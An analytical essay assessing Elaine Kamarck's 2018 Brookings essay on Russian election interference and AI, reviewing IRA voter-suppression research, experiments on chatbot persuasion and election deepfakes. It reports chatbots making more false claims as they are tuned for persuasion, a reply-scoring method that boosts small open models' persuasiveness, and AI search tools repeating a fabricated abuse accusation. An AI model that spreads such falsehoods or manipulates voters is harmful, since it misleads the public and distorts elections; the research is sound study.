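# Elaine Kamarck's 2018 Brookings essay "Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy"

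## What did the essay say about Russia and the 2016 election, and was it right?

*Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy* is an essay by the American political scientist Elaine Kamarck, which the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published in late 2018. It is about Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election and how artificial intelligence (AI) could make such interference worse. It belongs to Brookings' series *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018), in which scholars from across the institution wrote about AI's impact on their own fields. Kamarck's field is American elections and parties, and she has direct experience of it. She mentions in the essay that she was an at-large member of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party. Her account of why Hillary Clinton lost is therefore a Democrat's account, which is some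 reason to check its numbers, though not to dismiss it.

Kamarck wrote her essay before most of the serious research came out on what the Internet Research Agency (IRA) did, let alone on whether its campaign worked. The IRA was a company in St Petersburg whose staff ran fake American accounts on social media. Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, had obtained an indictment of it in February 2018, and in July Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, had warned that the lights were "blinking red again". The newest source in Kamarck's footnotes dates from 1 October 2018.

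Kamarck argues that social media helped democracy at the start of the 2010s, most famously in the Arab Spring, but had become a weapon against it by 2016. She concedes that foreign meddling in American elections is old, since France and England both had favourites in the days of Adams and Jefferson, but she thinks Russia's aim in 2016 was new. In her account, Russia wanted Clinton to lose, partly over sanctions and NATO and partly because Vladimir Putin hated her, but it also wanted Americans to lose faith in democracy itself, and it exploited the country's existing divisions, above all over race. AI, she says, adds new ways to do this: machines that argue with voters in live conversation, faked speech by candidates, and undetectable changes to vote counts. She closes with seven remedies.

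### Soft, sharp or hard power

The title uses a term from Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and Kamarck's former dean. Soft power, in the definition she quotes, is "getting others to want the outcomes that you want", and it "co-opts people rather than coerces them". Hard power, such as an army, works by force or payment. Kamarck uses Nye's idea without its benign associations. The Russians used words to make some Americans want to stay home on election day or vote for Jill Stein of the Green Party. She calls this the malevolent use of soft power, and later treats the phrase as another name for dirty tricks.

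Christopher Walker, of the National Endowment for Democracy, had already described authoritarian states as using "a malign mirror image" of soft power in *The Authoritarian Threat* (2016). By 2017 he and his colleague Jessica Ludwig had proposed the term "sharp power" instead for the way such states manipulate opinion abroad. Walker devoted another article to the term, *What Is "Sharp Power"?* (2018).

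Nye himself went further in 2018, arguing that the deceptive use of information is a kind of *hard* power. He reasoned that people attracted by a country's films or universities can still judge them and walk away, whereas lying to people about who is speaking and what is true takes that free choice from them, much as a threat would.

There is still a decent case for Kamarck's use of "soft power". A voter who read a post and stayed at home did so willingly, and if the post changed her mind, Russia got her to want what Russia wanted, which is nearly word for word Nye's definition. Attraction played a part too. The IRA's "Army of Jesus" Facebook page gathered more than 216,000 followers, who came because they liked its religious posts. On 1 November 2016, among these posts, its operators announced that Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance.

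But the people who followed a fake Black activist or a fake Christian were not drawn to Russia, and most would presumably have stopped following if they had known who was writing the posts. Nye has the stronger argument, at least about the fake accounts.

Whether the Russian campaign is labelled persuasion or deception affects the response. If it was persuasion, the natural answers are education and counter-argument, and any attempt to restrict it raises free speech concerns, whereas if it was deception, a government or platform can act against the false identity without restricting the opinion. A test of deception also separates fake accounts from open broadcasting, a boundary on which governments disagree. According to a Hoover Institution essay on information war, the Kremlin saw the "color revolutions" in neighbouring countries and the Arab Spring as American soft power used as a form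 of hybrid warfare, so Moscow could equally accuse Washington of "malevolent soft power".

### The fake activists and the Sanders groups

Kamarck thinks the press paid too much attention to Russian help for Donald Trump and too little to two efforts inside the Democratic electorate.

One Russian effort targeted Black voters. An IRA account called "Blacktivist" bought Instagram ads urging people to vote for Jill Stein and saying it was "not a wasted vote". Another account, "Woke Blacks", told its followers they would be better off not voting at all. Kamarck took these examples from Mueller's indictment and press reports about it, and guessed that there were many more.

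The other effort aimed at supporters of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination. The evidence for it is mixed. The indictment provides solid evidence, quoting an instruction to IRA staff to "use any opportunity to criticize Hillary and the rest", except Sanders and Trump. Kamarck also lists stories that circulated among Sanders voters (Clinton had Parkinson's disease, used a body double, murdered her opponents, armed ISIS) and cites volunteers who ran Sanders groups on Facebook and had spoken to HuffPost. John Mattes, who ran a group in San Diego, traced the suspicious traffic and found that 40 percent came from Macedonia and Albania, with more from Panama, the United States and places he could not identify. Another volunteer thought the accounts were there to push advertising, and later asked HuffPost to remove her name from the article because it focused only on Russians.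 Much of what flooded those groups may have come from people abroad making money from clicks, but Kamarck treats it as part of the Russian campaign without showing that it was.

### The turnout table

In the boldest part of the essay, Kamarck takes the difference between Barack Obama's 2012 vote and Clinton's 2016 vote in the counties that contain Detroit, Milwaukee and Philadelphia, and compares it with Trump's margin in each state.

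| County | Obama 2012 | Clinton 2016 | Fall | Trump's margin in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne (Michigan) | 595,846 | 519,444 | 76,402 | 10,704 |
| Milwaukee (Wisconsin) | 332,438 | 288,822 | 43,616 | 22,748 |
| Philadelphia (Pennsylvania) | 588,806 | 584,025 | 4,781 | 44,292 |

The fall in the Democratic vote in Wayne County was seven times Trump's margin in Michigan, and the fall in Milwaukee County was nearly twice his margin in Wisconsin. In Philadelphia, it was about a ninth of his margin in Pennsylvania. If Clinton had matched Obama's vote in all three counties, she would have won Michigan and Wisconsin but still lost Pennsylvania and the election. Trump won states worth 306 electoral votes. Without Michigan's 16 and Wisconsin's 10, he would have had 280, ten more than he needed.

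The table is weak evidence about Russia, partly because it counts every Democratic vote in the county, whoever cast it. A white autoworker in the Detroit suburbs who voted for Obama and then for Trump lowers the Wayne County figure by one, and so does a Detroiter who moved to another state, as many did in those years. Voting rules had also changed. In 2016, Wisconsin required photo identification in a presidential general election for the first time, and Kamarck herself says such laws fall hardest on Black voters.

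Kamarck also cites more relevant figures, Washington Post estimates that Black turnout fell by 12.4 percent in Michigan, 12.3 percent in Wisconsin and 2.1 percent in Pennsylvania. But the IRA's fake activists addressed Black Americans across the country, which does not by itself explain why the fall was about six times as large in Michigan as in Pennsylvania.

Kamarck argues that Clinton's lack of Obama's appeal cannot fully explain the fall in Black turnout in 2016. Black turnout also rose in 2000 and 2004, when the Democrats ran Al Gore and John Kerry, neither of them charismatic, and Clinton faced an opponent whose campaign Kamarck calls overtly racist. But the level of turnout matters more here than whether it rose or fell. Census Bureau surveys put Black turnout at roughly 60 percent in 2004, close to 67 percent in 2012 and roughly 60 percent again in 2016. The absence of the first Black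 president from the ballot could account for that whole drop, without any Russian influence.

Kamarck is more careful in her text than in her table. She allows for "many contributing factors" and calls Russian intervention "a likely suspect", which justifies an investigation but is not a finding.

### What investigators established about the campaign

The fullest official account came a year later, in October 2019, with the second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. The committee, which had a Republican chairman, worked from data that Facebook, Twitter and Google had handed over. Its findings support nearly everything Kamarck wrote about what the IRA did and what it wanted.

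The senators found that the IRA targeted no group of Americans more than African-Americans. More than 66 percent of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race. The Blacktivist page alone drew 11.2 million engagements (such as likes, shares and comments), and five of the IRA's ten leading Instagram accounts dealt with African-American issues. The senators also found that left-leaning IRA accounts supported Sanders or Stein at Clinton's expense. They confirmed the wider aim as well, since most of the material never mentioned a candidate and activity rose after the election, by 238 percent on Instagram, when the left-leaning accounts began stirring up anger against Trump.

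On voter suppression, the committee relied partly on Young Mie Kim, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Russian Groups Interfered in Elections with Sophisticated Digital Campaign Strategies*, Kim (2018) examined 3,519 IRA advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. She found calls to boycott the election, promotion of third-party candidates and attacks on Clinton, all directed at nonwhite or likely Clinton voters, and nothing comparable directed at the right. In an August 2018 memo, Kim wrote that the IRA first recruited nonwhite users, through promoted events and other means, and later sent them messages meant to keep them from voting for Clinton.

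The committee's findings give less support to Kamarck's suggestion that the Russians might have used the Clinton campaign's internal modelling of voters, which Russian hackers had stolen, to find people who were wavering towards a third party. Facebook had a tool that let advertisers upload a list of named targets, but the IRA never used it. It chose its audiences by broad location and interest, a method Facebook called "relatively rudimentary". Before the election it aimed 32 advertisements at Michigan and 55 at Wisconsin, overwhelmingly about police brutality. Researchers advising the committee thought the choice of places had more to do with race than with swing states.

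All this concerns activity and intent. Counts of posts and engagements cannot tell anyone how many people stayed at home.

### Did it change any votes?

Two studies have tried to find out by following individual voters, and they reach different answers about different things.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov had interviewed these users in April 2016, again before the election, and afterwards about how they had voted. The researchers collected everything posted by the accounts these people followed, some 1.2 billion tweets, and picked out those from the IRA. This let them test whether people with more Russian material in their feeds changed their minds more than others did.

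Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. One of their voting measures bears directly on Kamarck's claim because it counted a Clinton supporter who abstained or voted for a third party as a gain for Trump, and they found no meaningful relationship there either. In their simulation of the vote, the Russian posts changed Trump's support by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

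The pattern of exposure helps explain why. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of it, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about 4 Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

That is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets converted people to Trump. It is much weaker evidence about whether a suppression campaign affected Black Democrats in Detroit. One percent of this sample is fifteen people, and the heavily exposed were mostly Republicans, so the estimates rely heavily on the voters a suppression campaign would have had least reason to target. Eady and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only Twitter, could see what was in a feed but not what anyone read, and did not run an experiment.

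*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) studied about 13,500 people who installed a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified 59,771 advertisements that discouraged voting by calling for a boycott, giving false instructions, promoting third parties or attacking the candidate whom the target would normally support. A separate firm then checked state records to see whether each participant had voted. This is more reliable than asking people, who tend to claim that they voted when they did not.

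Minority users in mostly nonwhite counties of battleground states received four times as many of these advertisements as their white neighbours, according to UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. To estimate the effect on turnout, Kim and colleagues weighted the people who had seen none of the advertisements to match those who had on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting. Turnout was 65.89 percent among people who had seen the advertisements and 67.75 percent among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 points, which the researchers call small. Among nonwhite voters in minority counties of battleground states, the gap was 17.3 points.

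If that last number is right, Kamarck's suspicion is much more plausible. But 17 points from a few online advertisements is far more than experiments with campaign advertising usually find, and the estimate is imprecise because it comes from a small part of the sample. People targeted for suppression may also differ from their neighbours in ways that the 35 variables miss. The average result is fragile too, because neither difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared the exposed only with people who had seen other political advertisements, or only with those who had seen none.

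Kim and colleagues equate the 1.86-point gap with about 4.7 million lost votes nationally, but that figure is correct only if all of the roughly 250 million adults in the country saw such advertisements. They also compare it with a popular-vote margin of 4.9 million, but Clinton's actual lead was about 2.9 million.

The study's estimate covers advertisements from every sponsor that had failed to register with the authorities, not only the Russian ones from the IRA. For example, a man in Florida ran one campaign that Kim and colleagues mention, which told people to "vote from home". By Facebook's count, 11.4 million Americans saw at least one IRA advertisement over two years, fewer than one adult in twenty, and more than half of the views came after the election.

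Neither study covers the IRA's main channel to Black Americans, its ordinary unpaid posts, which included about 61,500 on Facebook and 116,000 on Instagram. The IRA spent only about $100,000 on advertising over two years, while its operations cost around $1.25 million a month. Eady and colleagues had no data from Facebook or Instagram. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded unpaid posts because people choose which pages to follow, whereas advertisements arrive unasked. Kamarck's claim about turnout is therefore still open where it is most plausible, in the effect of these posts on Black Americans. I doubt the posts had a large effect, since most campaign messages do little, but Michigan was close enough that a small effect could have mattered there.

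Kamarck's broader claim, that Russia's target was faith in democracy, may hold even if the campaign didn't affect turnout. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so leading many to doubt the legitimacy of the 2016 result. If so, a table implying that Russia may have tipped Michigan and Wisconsin adds slightly to that damage.

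## Can AI persuade voters in live conversation, as the essay predicted?

In 2016, campaigns trying to win back voters, like the Russians, first had to find out who was wavering and why, and then send those people a message. Kamarck predicts that AI will do both at once. She imagines an automated or human voice on the telephone that hears what is bothering a voter and responds immediately, perhaps with "Don't waste your vote" for someone drawn to a third party, or a warning about health insurance for someone who is ill. A hostile power could use the same technique to feed doubts, for example by telling a voter who thinks Clinton is a crook that she also made money selling arms to ISIS. The system, which Kamarck calls "high-frequency trading in political persuasion", would learn from each reply which messages worked.

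Kamarck made this prediction four years before ChatGPT came out. It combines four claims, some of which could be right while others are wrong: that a machine can change minds in conversation, that tailoring the message to the person makes it more persuasive, that the system can improve by learning from responses, and that people outside a paid study will be willing to talk to it.

### Can a machine change a voter's mind?

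In the most direct test, about two months before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale of 0 to 100, and had each exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for one of the two. *Nature* published the results in December 2025. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger figure is roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

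Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment around the 2025 national elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in both countries. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports a shift of 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, but few people have firm views on psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

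A much larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes chatbots persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Averaged across the study's conditions, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100. Conversation was more persuasive than reading a 200-word argument by the same model, by 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52 percent for its GPT-4.5.

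Other experiments had less impressive results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 10,000 people, found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video.

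The instructions that Chen and colleagues gave their chatbot may explain much of the difference. Those instructions drew on research into door-to-door canvassing and told the chatbot to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight styles of persuasion, this "deep canvassing" did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, 27 percent better than the plain instruction.

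By 2026, chatbots were more persuasive than professionals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine, and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. About eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

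The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

Kamarck was thinking of telephone calls, where that edge may largely disappear. Reading one of those 294-word replies aloud at about 150 words a minute would take about two minutes, and many listeners would interrupt or hang up. On the phone, a machine may be only as good as an excellent human caller, though Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and rapport may matter more in speech. The machine's advantage would then be its lower cost. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents on computing per chat, while the canvassers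 in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour.

Most of the effect also fades. After a month, about a third remained in the American candidate experiment, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), and between 36 and 42 percent remained in the British one. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

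### Does it help to know the voter?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues share some of Kamarck's expectations about tailored messages. They argue that "microtargeting", or fitting messages to individuals or small groups, has been limited because someone had to profile all those people and write for each of them, and because the people could not reply. Language models may remove both limits.

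The British study tested how much more persuasive a model becomes when it uses information about the person. In one version, Hackenburg and colleagues told the model what the person thought at the start and why. In others, they trained the model on conversations labelled with personal details such as age, gender and party, or used such details to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

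That is a small effect for a technique that has worried people since 2016, but it doesn't refute Kamarck. The experiments compared a chatbot that knew about the person beforehand with one that did not, and both could respond to what the person wrote. Her imagined caller doesn't need a file on the voter either, because the voter tells it what is wrong. The advantage of conversation over a written argument, about 3 points, is closer to what she had in mind, though some of it may come from the extra facts a conversation has room for. Because knowing about the person beforehand adds little, stolen voter data like the data Russia took from the Clinton campaign would do little to improve what a chatbot writes, but it could still help an operator decide whom to contact.

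### Learning from the replies

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to building the learning system that Kamarck describes. They trained a second model to predict which reply would move a person's opinion most, using 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest.

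Scoring possible replies added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open models, which anyone can download and modify. One small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial system. The leading commercial models gained about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations brought no significant gain.

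The result for small models is the most relevant to hostile states, because a government running its own modified model doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards. Those safeguards may do little to prevent ordinary political advocacy anyway. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots built on four models agreed in every conversation to argue for the assigned position on immigration or the minimum wage.

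A real campaign would find it harder to learn this way. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions before and after each chat, but a campaign sees only the replies, and a voter who writes "good point" may just want to end the chat. Chen and colleagues warn that how persuasive people think a message is rarely matches how much it changes their views.

Campaigns currently use the replies in a simpler way, as a sort of opinion poll. Tom Carroll, co-founder of the campaign chatbot company Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that it informs campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most often. People then use those results to write the next round of messages.

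### True and false claims

In Kamarck's example, the machine tries smears until one works, moving on to a story about Benghazi if "Hillary the killer" meets with scepticism. The experiments suggest that a persuasive machine will make false claims even when nobody asks it to. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of their chatbots' claims as accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of its claims false.

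Making false claims does not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it became no more convincing. David Rand, a senior author of both the British study and the *Nature* paper, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more supporting facts eventually runs out of true ones. If so, even an honest campaign's chatbot could end up making false claims. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign does not endorse.

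Voters can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

### Getting people to talk

Campaigns have been trying conversational AI since December 2023, when Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI phone caller named Ashley. It answered voters' questions without a script, in a deliberately robotic voice, and told them it was an AI. Daniels lost her party's primary in April 2024.

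In the 2026 midterms, the campaigns that drew press attention for using AI chatbots used them in text messages. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person usually writes the opening text and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. Convos had about 50 campaign clients by July 2026, up from 10 in 2025. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Republicans have adopted such tools faster than Democrats, but that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", also used one.

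Few voters reply when a chatbot messages them. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos to message more than 1 million voters, which led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. The group's candidate won by a large margin, so the chatbot probably didn't decide the race. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another such company, told Javaid that its 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

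Chen and colleagues got a similarly low response when they advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. In each case, there was about one conversation for every hundred messages sent or people reached. Companies selling chatbots have an incentive to report high reply rates, which makes the low figures more credible.

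Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that chatbots work as well on the public as on survey participants, while advertisements keep only 1 percent of their effect. The median expert they consulted thought advertisements would keep 14 percent. At that rate, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

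Voters may also start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some about politics. The company behind such a chatbot doesn't have to persuade anyone to reply, so it could have far more influence than a campaign sending texts. Kamarck, who worried about rival campaigns and foreign powers, did not consider this possibility.

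### How many conversations would it take?

A simple sum gives an idea of the scale. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2 percent of completed conversations move a voter from one candidate to the other. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, so the average conversation shifts the margin by 0.04 votes. Overturning Trump's 2016 margin in Michigan would then take about:

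10,704 ÷ 0.04 = 267,600 conversations

Two percent is a plausible persuasion rate immediately after a chat. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* quotes a news article reporting that, in the American experiment, one in 35 people who had not planned to vote for Trump said they would after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. The pro-Harris chatbot persuaded one in 21 of those who had not planned to vote for Harris. If half the people a campaign talks to already support its candidate, these rates come to about 1.4 and 2.4 percent of all conversations.

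But Clinton and Trump together received only about 4.5 million votes in Michigan. If a campaign had texted every one of those voters and one in a hundred had talked to its chatbot, it would have had about 45,000 conversations and shifted the margin by roughly 1,800 votes, a sixth of what it needed. The effect may have been even smaller, since people who choose to discuss politics with a campaign probably have firmer views than most.

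Timing also makes the task harder. If only a third of the effect lasts a month, a campaign that held its conversations in early October would need about 800,000 of them. The campaign could wait until the last few days, when Kamarck thinks news has the most influence on undecided voters, but it would then have less time to get replies, and many people would already have voted.

The calculation also assumes the other side does nothing. If both campaigns reach similar voters with equally good chatbots, the effects largely cancel out. To change the result, a campaign would need better chatbots or wider reach than its opponent.

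A covert operation might face no direct competitor, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some such operations already use AI to converse with the public. It would still have to get strangers to answer, which the Internet Research Agency did by slowly building popular pages. If it aimed to keep people from voting, as in 2016, each success would change the margin by one vote instead of two, so it would need about 535,000 conversations at the same 2 percent success rate. Fact-heavy chats are also less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions, so the success rate for abstention could well be lower.

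A similar number of conversations could change the result of a much closer election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At 0.04 votes per conversation, about 13,400 conversations would have been enough to overturn that margin, not many more than Convos reported over three weeks in Wisconsin.

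## Have faked speech and hidden changes to vote counts become real dangers?

A chatbot has to win voters over one at a time, but a single convincing fake seen by millions of people, or a single break-in that changes the result, could be enough to realize the other two dangers Kamarck foresaw. Political fakes are now common, though there is little evidence that they have changed an election. Nobody is publicly known to have used AI to change a vote count, and paper ballots would make such a change much harder to hide than she feared.

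### Putting words in someone's mouth

In her Brookings essay, Kamarck describes a technique that Joon Son Chung, a computer scientist at Oxford, was developing to dub news clips into other languages. The software takes footage of a person and a separate speech recording, and redraws the mouth to match the recording. Kamarck wrote that this required a lot of video, which made world leaders such as Barack Obama especially vulnerable. She expected that to change, and noted that even small campaigns film their opponents' appearances.

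The technology was already changing when Kamarck wrote. In 2017, a team at the University of Washington used 17 hours of Obama's weekly addresses to learn how his mouth moved. Chung's system, from the same year, needed only still pictures of a person because it had learned how mouths move from many other speakers. Generative AI takes this second approach much further. By 2023, companies were selling software that could copy a voice from about a minute of speech, so a forger no longer needed an impressionist or a suitable old recording.

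The older method is still in use. A video that circulated in 2026 appeared to show the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, criticising Donald Trump over the war in Iran. Its makers seem to have started with real footage of a speech she gave in Rome on 3 March, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*. Four false claims of this kind about Meloni had drawn 18 million views on X by the end of April.

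Faked video is now good enough to use in politics. CNN reporter Dale described a March 2026 advertisement in which Senate Republicans showed a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, talking to the camera for more than a minute. In an experiment at Utah Valley University, fake videos changed opinions about as much as real ones, and viewers found them at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

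Software isn't a dependable check either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### Fakes in the last days of a campaign

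Kamarck argues that whoever fakes damaging speech by a candidate 48 hours before election day "is likely to gain from it". She compares this to the advantage of moving first in war. Her two examples of late news that seems to have lost a candidate votes are the report of George W. Bush's old arrest for drunk driving, just before the 2000 election, and the FBI's reopening of its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails in 2016. But both stories were true, and the whole American press covered them. A fake has to spread without that coverage or fool the press as well.

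The case closest to her scenario comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. It came out during a legal quiet period, which limited how the media could rebut it. Šimečka's party finished second, five points behind Robert Fico's Smer, and people began to call this the first election swung by a deepfake.

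There is no good evidence that the faked recording changed the result of Slovakia's 2023 election. Nobody measured its effect on votes, and its maker is still unknown. The size of its audience is also unknown, because it spread partly through private messages. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who examined the case in 2024, put more weight on Slovaks' low trust in institutions, years of pro-Russian disinformation, and the politicians who shared the recording.

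On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he acted alone and wanted to warn people about AI. State investigators estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls. Nobody measured how many people stayed home because of them, but they can't have changed the result, because Biden won by more than 40 points through write-in votes, without his name on the ballot.

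The fake about Talarico reached far more people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who said he was Talarico's former pupil and accused him of sexual assault. Lead Stories telephoned the real former pupil the next day for *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He said that he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had never abused him and had been "a great teacher", and that someone had probably used pictures from his Facebook page.

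Several groups of researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked network known for fake whistleblowers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing it had also shared the network's earlier material, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. A week later, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

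By then, AI had also helped spread the story. Nearly 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview above Google's search results, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Just after a new accusation appears, there may be nothing reliable about it online, so a search finds mainly the accusation itself. Brandt thinks the Russians may have benefited from this without planning it.

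Kamarck did not foresee this new problem. People know that a stranger's post on X may be false, but they may well trust an answer from Google. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But people who see an AI Overview have often just typed a question into a search engine and may not think of that as using a chatbot.

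Talarico won the seat from the Republicans, as CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) reported. His win doesn't prove that the video lost him no votes, because he might have won by more without it. The view count on X doesn't measure any harm either, because it includes brief views and views by people who can't vote in Texas.

The case also differs from Kamarck's forecast in two ways. She expected forgers to fake the candidate, who appears in plenty of footage, but the Russians faked an accuser. Few people know what a candidate's former pupil looks or sounds like, so the imitation doesn't have to be very good. She also expected the fake to appear two days before the election, but the Russians released theirs two weeks before. Most Texans vote early, so a fake released in the last two days would have reached most of them after they had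 voted. Early voting gives forgers a reason to act sooner, but that also leaves more time for a denial to reach people who have not yet voted.

This sort of trick does not require AI, though AI saves a network from having to find an impersonator. In 2024, the Russian network Storm-1516 used a stolen identity to make a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. The AI Incident Database records that the accusation reportedly reached millions of people and that many took it for a deepfake, but the Russians had used a human impersonator.

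### Did fakes matter less than people feared?

Evidence from 2024 suggests that AI disinformation was a much smaller problem that year than experts had warned. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes their predictions of a "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud flooding the campaign. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world and found no intention to deceive in half of them, since some were satire and others were campaigns openly using AI. They thought that forgers could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

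These findings have limits, because fact-checkers can only count fakes they recognise, and a small share of misinformation could still include one very damaging item. But they suggest that the supply of fakes was never the main constraint on misinformation. In 2016, anyone who wanted to believe that Clinton was a murderer could find plenty of material without AI.

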